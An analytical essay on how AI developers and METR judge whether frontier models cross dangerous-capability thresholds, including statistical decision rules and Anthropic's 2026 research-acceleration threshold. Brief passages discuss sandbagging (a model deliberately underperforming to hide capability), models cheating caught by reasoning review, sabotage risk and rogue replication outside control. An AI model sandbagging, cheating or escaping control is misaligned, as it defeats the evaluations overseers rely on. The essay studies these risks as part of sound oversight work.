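At first, the easy test clears most harmless models and misses very few dangerous ones. Once nearly every model can pass it, the test no longer clears the harmless ones, so the company replaces it with a harder test. The harder test clears harmless models again, but it misses 30% of dangerous models, because longer and more difficult tasks give even a capable model more ways to fail. A below-threshold result on the harder test is therefore much weaker evidence that a model is harmless.

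A developer could avoid the trade-off by using a hard test that dangerous models almost always pass, but it would have to show that they do. Hard tests also take longer, as the laboratory trial in the previous section did. Anthropic supported that trial partly to move beyond the easy biology tests, but found the results ambiguous.

When a test can no longer rule out a capability, a company may have to rely on judgment alone. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, although its policy required such a report only for models above the threshold.

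### Safeguards without a verdict

A company that can't rule out a dangerous capability can apply the stronger safeguards without concluding that the model has it. This is often called precautionary treatment. In practice, the company is adopting the reversed null hypothesis, assuming the model has the capability until evidence shows otherwise.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its next level of safeguards, ASL-3, although it had not established that the model had passed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could no longer do so. Anthropic had anticipated in a footnote to its policy that there might be a substantial period when models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still couldn't exclude the risk.

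OpenAI took a similar approach. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it described how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding its tests and adding security controls. It later cited these steps as a precedent for its approach to cybersecurity. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user, as High in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did the same with its GPT-5 reasoning model in August.

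By July 2026, precautionary treatment had become routine. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including the smallest and cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI still had to clear them for other thresholds, and judged all three below High in AI self-improvement. Treating a model as above one threshold also raises the question of whether it has reached the next. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to follow any move to ASL-3 with a further assessment to confirm that the model didn't need ASL-4.

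In one case, later evidence supported the precaution. In August 2026, OpenAI found that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements before making a final decision. After more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model did meet the threshold. If it had waited for that conclusion, it would have handled a Critical model under weaker security for several weeks. One case doesn't show how often such precaution is necessary.

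Precaution reduces the harm from a false negative only as far as the safeguards work. Eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risks in question. That may be right, but the change shows that a company can alter how much protection a precautionary decision provides without changing its conclusion about the model.

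Precaution also depends on how burdensome the safeguards are. Anthropic found the burden of implementing ASL-3 reasonable. It expects higher levels to be much harder, and cites a RAND report that describes its own strongest security standard as "currently not possible". The more burdensome the safeguards, the more reason a company has to interpret an ambiguous result as showing that the model is below the threshold, and the prospect of delaying a release by a year is a strong reason.

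### A weak case for wider action

Anthropic planned to change its own behavior when a model reached a threshold, and to use the evidence from its tests to persuade governments and other companies to act too. But it found that its uncertainty left it with "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

Anthropic needed to know whether it could rule out the danger, and it couldn't, so ambiguous results were enough to justify safeguards at the company. The same results can fail to persuade others. A government considering costly rules for every developer, for example, may want evidence that the danger exists, which Anthropic didn't have either.

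A government could reverse the burden of proof, as environmental regulators do for some contaminated sites. Anthropic could also have made a stronger case with the evidence it had by estimating the probability of danger and explaining its reasoning. "We cannot rule it out" is true whether the chance of danger is 3% or 60%, while an estimate would have let others decide whether the risk was high enough to justify acting. The estimate would have been partly subjective, but the decision to add safeguards was partly subjective too.

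### Judgment or fixed criteria

OpenAI says its verdicts reflect "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and Anthropic's current approach is similar. Developers could instead set the tests, passing scores and permitted error rates in advance, and clear only the models that meet them.

Anthropic's first policy specified its evaluations in advance. The company stopped doing this in 2024 because preset tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold required, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. These objections are serious. A company that had committed in 2023 to a particular biology quiz and passing score might now be adding safeguards for every small model that could pass it, and one that had committed to a particular scaffold would be underestimating newer models.

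Statistical criteria also address only part of the argument. A confidence interval can't show that a company thought of every threat, and a company can calculate a precise bound from broken tasks. Experts who examine the failures can notice these problems. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, companies combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats safety cases as a long-term goal and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI is hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

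The main argument for fixed criteria is that the company judging the model wants to release it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, report Anthropic's concern that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since this could have led to costly safeguards or a pause. Version 3.0 reduced that incentive by relaxing the requirements that apply once a model crosses a threshold. But Williams and Freund note that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The current version requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions, or when Anthropic's oversight trust requests a review.

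In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle and argues that the policy therefore depends on trust in Anthropic. He complains that nobody knew which result from the biology exercises would have changed the verdict, and this complaint applies to holistic judgment in general.

Writing the argument down in detail helps critics somewhat, because they can see which claim to dispute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its case about misaligned models as eight numbered claims, followed by a section on how the assessment could be wrong. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the limitations section includes the possibility that they are stronger than Anthropic believes. But verbal estimates such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" are hard to combine, and two readers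 may understand them differently.

A company can combine fixed rules and judgment in the same argument. The premise about error is a statistical claim, so the company can commit to an error rate and a required power before testing each new model. It can still update its tasks, so it isn't tied to a test from years ago. It can use judgment to assess the threats, the elicitation and the forecast.

The company would also need a rule for cases where experts disagree with the statistical result. The safest rule would let experts withhold clearance from a model that meets the statistical criteria, but not clear one that fails them. Suppose a test misses 5% of models at the threshold. If experts then cleared one in five of the dangerous models that the test had caught, the miss rate would rise to 24%. Letting experts only withhold clearance can't raise the miss rate, although it will produce more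 false alarms. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly made safeguards the default when the company couldn't make its case, but it left Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer to decide whether the case was good enough.

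## Two clearances compared: a threshold outside and a threshold inside the confidence interval

Safety frameworks leave the error rate to judgment. This matters little when a model is far below a threshold, because almost any sensible decision rule clears it. The choice of rule matters much more when the threshold lies inside the confidence interval. METR had a wide margin when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, but Anthropic had almost none in November 2026, when it judged whether AI had doubled the pace of its research.

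### The margin in METR's assessment of GPT-5

METR considered whether GPT-5 might contribute to a catastrophe by automating AI research or by copying itself and running outside anyone's control, which METR calls rogue replication. When METR later assessed a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it restated its earlier conclusion that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose either risk.

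The central measurement was the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. *tdko's Shortform* reported METR's estimate for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's earlier o3. For Codex-Max, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The top of that range is about 2.2 times the estimate. If GPT-5's range had the same proportions, its top would be about five hours.

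The table shows how far off GPT-5's estimate could be without changing the conclusion, using the 40-hour horizon from the earlier example as the danger level. It starts with the estimate and adds a correction for one error at a time, assuming that each error is at its full size and made the model look too weak. The factors for human times and failed attempts come from ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. The last factor is the rise in GPT-5's estimate when METR enlarged its set of tasks.

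| Error added | Multiplies the horizon by | Horizon so far |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.3 hours |
| Sampling error | 2.2 | 4.9 hours |
| Systematic error in the human completion times | 2.3 | 11 hours |
| Leaving out humans' failed attempts | 1.47 | 17 hours |
| A different mix of tasks | 1.55 | 26 hours |

All four errors together still leave GPT-5 well below 40 hours. This is a harsh test, because the errors would rarely all be in the same direction and the last partly overlaps with the first. GPT-5 would reach 40 hours only if weak elicitation had also lowered its measured result by a further factor of 1.5. If weak elicitation were the only error, that factor would have to be more than 17.

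A model that deliberately underperforms could hide any amount of capability, so METR needed other evidence that GPT-5 wasn't doing this. It used the AI review of GPT-5's reasoning and the checklist of questions for OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that the review also caught many cases of the model cheating. The checklist is reliable only if OpenAI's answers are true, and a false assurance could undermine the conclusion more than any error in the table. METR says that many of its robustness checks on Codex-Max also relied on specific assurances from OpenAI, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve that assessment before METR published it.

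Some evidence suggested that the time horizon overstated AI capabilities. METR tested an AI agent on a few real software tasks and found that its code often passed all automated tests but very rarely passed manual review. This makes a false negative about automated research somewhat less likely, although the agent may not have been GPT-5.

METR's conclusion also covered models that OpenAI had yet to build. In the Codex-Max assessment, METR checked whether the model fit the historical trend, extrapolated that trend and compared the predicted capabilities with its threat models. The margin between the confidence interval and a threshold shrinks quickly. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, eight months after OpenAI released GPT-5, and METR's interval for the new model's time horizon extended to 55 hours. That interval included a 40-hour threshold, which had been far outside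 the interval for GPT-5.

### A threshold defined as a doubling

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for automated AI research, which is met if a model can do the work of the company's researchers or if AI dramatically speeds up the company's progress. In practice, Anthropic has treated a dramatic speedup as a doubling. In July 2026, Anthropic cleared Claude Opus 5 on both counts. It said the model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, and did not cross the threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration".

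Under the policy in force in November 2026, the threshold applies when Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" the acceleration, so the company can meet it before progress has sped up.

Anthropic measures the speed of progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a technical summary, says that the index puts models and benchmarks on the same scale, and that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots the scores against time, chooses an earlier model as a breakpoint, and fits one straight line before it and another after it. Then

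slope ratio = index points gained per year after the breakpoint ÷ index points gained per year before it

A ratio of 1 means that progress has continued at the old speed, and a ratio of 2 means that it has doubled.

*Over eight months of progress in two* quotes an earlier fit by Anthropic, based on eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6, in which the index rose by about 13.6 points a year. Doubling that rate would give 27.2 points a year, only 1.6 more than the 25.6 given by a ratio of 1.88. Anthropic had described a later model, Opus 4.7, as within the error bars of the old trend when it was 1.0 points above the line.

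It can also take several models to tell a faster trend from a single jump. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend line, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Anthropic at first reported a one-time jump. With scores from more models, it concluded in the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card that a change of slope fit better.

### Both decision rules applied to the November estimates

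Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the system card's estimate of the acceleration was 1.88, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 refits gave a ratio of 2 or more. (A refit repeats the estimate, typically on resampled data, to show how much it could vary.)

The second estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published four days before the release. METR estimated that index scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before it, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The two estimates use much of the same data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

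| Estimate | Ratio | 95% interval | Score rule, threshold of 2 | Bound rule, threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.88 | 1.62–2.28 | Clear | Do not clear |
| METR | 1.9 | 1.5–2.8 | Clear | Do not clear |

The score rule uses only the estimate, and the bound rule uses the top of the interval. Both intervals exclude 1, so they show that progress has accelerated, but they include values well below 2, so they don't show that it has doubled.

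If the errors follow a bell curve, Anthropic's interval implies a standard error of about 0.17. With a 5% error limit, the bound rule would then clear only estimates of about 1.72 or lower. To clear an estimate of 1.88, Anthropic would have to cut the standard error to about 0.07, which would take roughly five times as much independent data. Extra benchmark questions probably wouldn't provide that data, because the later slope depends on the few leading models Anthropic has built since the breakpoint, and it can't build five times as many just to measure the slope.

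The refits give a rough idea of how bad a missed crossing would have to be, compared with a false alarm, to change the decision. Suppose Anthropic treated 32 in 100 as the probability that the ratio was at least 2. The odds would be 32 to 68, so clearing the model would make sense only if a missed crossing were no more than about twice as bad as a false alarm. Few people who worry about automated AI research would accept that. But the 32% ignores other evidence and any error that all the refits share, so it isn't really the probability that the model crossed the threshold.

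The choice of analysis is one such source of error. METR's estimated ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

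The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's estimate was about 1.7 in an earlier system card, and that adding recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old rate.

METR's overall judgment is more uncertain than its statistical interval. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

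### How much of the acceleration AI caused

The slope ratio measures how fast the models are improving, whatever the reason, but Anthropic's threshold concerns acceleration that AI causes. Hiring more researchers or buying more computing power could raise the ratio without bringing the company closer to the threshold.

METR is confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to scale up its training compute faster. It guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but considers that figure substantially uncertain. It also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

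If the 80% refers to the increase above the old rate, a ratio of 1.9 means AI alone multiplied the rate by 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72. The table adjusts both estimates and their intervals in the same way.

| AI's share of the increase | AI-caused ratio, from Anthropic's estimate | AI-caused ratio, from METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.53 (1.37–1.77) | 1.54 (1.30–2.08) |
| 80% | 1.70 (1.50–2.02) | 1.72 (1.40–2.44) |
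| 100% | 1.88 (1.62–2.28) | 1.90 (1.50–2.80) |

With Anthropic's interval, the bound rule would clear the model if AI's share were below about 78%, but with METR's wider interval the share would have to be below about 56%. Separating the causes therefore gives Anthropic its best statistical argument for being below the threshold. But the argument requires an upper limit on AI's share, and METR's 60% is a very uncertain guess. Treating it as known would make the result look far more precise than it is.

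A slope fitted to a whole year can also understate the current rate. If progress had sped up steadily from the old rate in October 2025 and averaged 1.88 times that rate over the next year, it would have reached about 2.8 times the old rate by the end of that year. Anthropic's progress may not have accelerated so steadily, but an average below 2 doesn't show that the latest rate is below 2.

### Why Anthropic cleared the released model

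In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic said it did not think its use of the model was doubling the company's overall pace of AI research. This claim covers only one model, which could have contributed less than a doubling even if all of Anthropic's AI systems together had doubled its progress. Mowshowitz says that METR's estimate of the acceleration refers to a newer internal model, called Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3.

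Anthropic also pointed to the model's limitations. METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released one, and still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate such research at Anthropic. But the early version solved a clear majority of the tasks in an internal benchmark, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work.

Mowshowitz accepts that the model probably can't automate the whole process, but says this is by far the harder of the two ways to meet the threshold. He thinks the limitations Anthropic listed would not be hard to overcome. His main objection is that Anthropic can't rule out a doubling when nearly a third of refits are at or above the threshold of 2.

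He is right about the data but wrong that Anthropic's policy requires it to treat Mythos 5.2 as having reached the threshold. The 2025 policy would have required this, but the current one no longer requires a reversed null hypothesis, so Anthropic doesn't have to assume that a model has reached the threshold when the estimate is inconclusive.

The day after the release, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The filing is consistent with the system card if the card concerns what Mythos 5.2 has done so far and the filing concerns what Anthropic expects. Mowshowitz agrees that future models will obviously meet the threshold, but thinks Anthropic had already met it on observed progress.

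In the filing, Anthropic also warns investors that it has in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it occurred, and may fail to again. The "expect" part of the threshold reduces that danger because the company doesn't have to wait for a precise measurement of progress that has already happened. This only works if Anthropic is willing to act on its own forecast.

### The public and private versions of the August report

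Anthropic had faced a similar decision in August. In its public risk report, it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

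METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement may have been accurate as a best guess, but it omitted how close that guess was to the threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR describes the threshold as an early warning, so the risk can be low whether or not a model has crossed it. Anthropic could therefore have judged the risk correctly while being wrong about whether its models had crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes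 METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR investigated for about eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 staff and gave Anthropic a report of roughly 100 pages. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. But readers can apply the bound rule only to the index, which isn't the evidence METR relied on most.

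Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as a trade-off. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

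### The staff survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model was very low. The argument relied heavily on the survey of 16 employees mentioned earlier. METR concluded in its review that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

The small sample was one reason. Anthropic had also counted a missing response to one question as a no, which matters with only 16 people. If all 16 had answered no, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar employees who would say yes would be 17%. If the missing answer would have been yes and the other 15 were no, the bound would be 26%.

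METR also criticized the survey's framing and its coarse answer options. A larger sample would not have fixed either problem. Employees who say that a model can't replace a researcher may still do their own work much faster with it. METR found that Anthropic's whole argument overlooked this possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR later estimated that the faster growth began in October 2025, so progress had probably already sped up when Anthropic published the February report.

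People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomized trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools made them faster. This shows why METR was reluctant to treat opinions as measurements. Overestimating AI's help would tend to cause a false alarm, though, so it doesn't explain why staff might overlook a dangerous capability.

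Later polls at Anthropic had the same difficulty. Staff who used its most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Yet the index suggests that the company's progress had roughly doubled. Both figures could be right if much of the extra work was less valuable, or if research still had to wait for experiments to finish. The staff could also have overestimated the gain.

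METR recommended a larger survey with different framing and more detailed answer options, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning. After receiving the review, Anthropic prepared changes to the public report, and METR based a second review on the changes it expected. METR noted that the report also relied on other internal evidence, including research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

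METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It was persuaded by evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated research in a key field.
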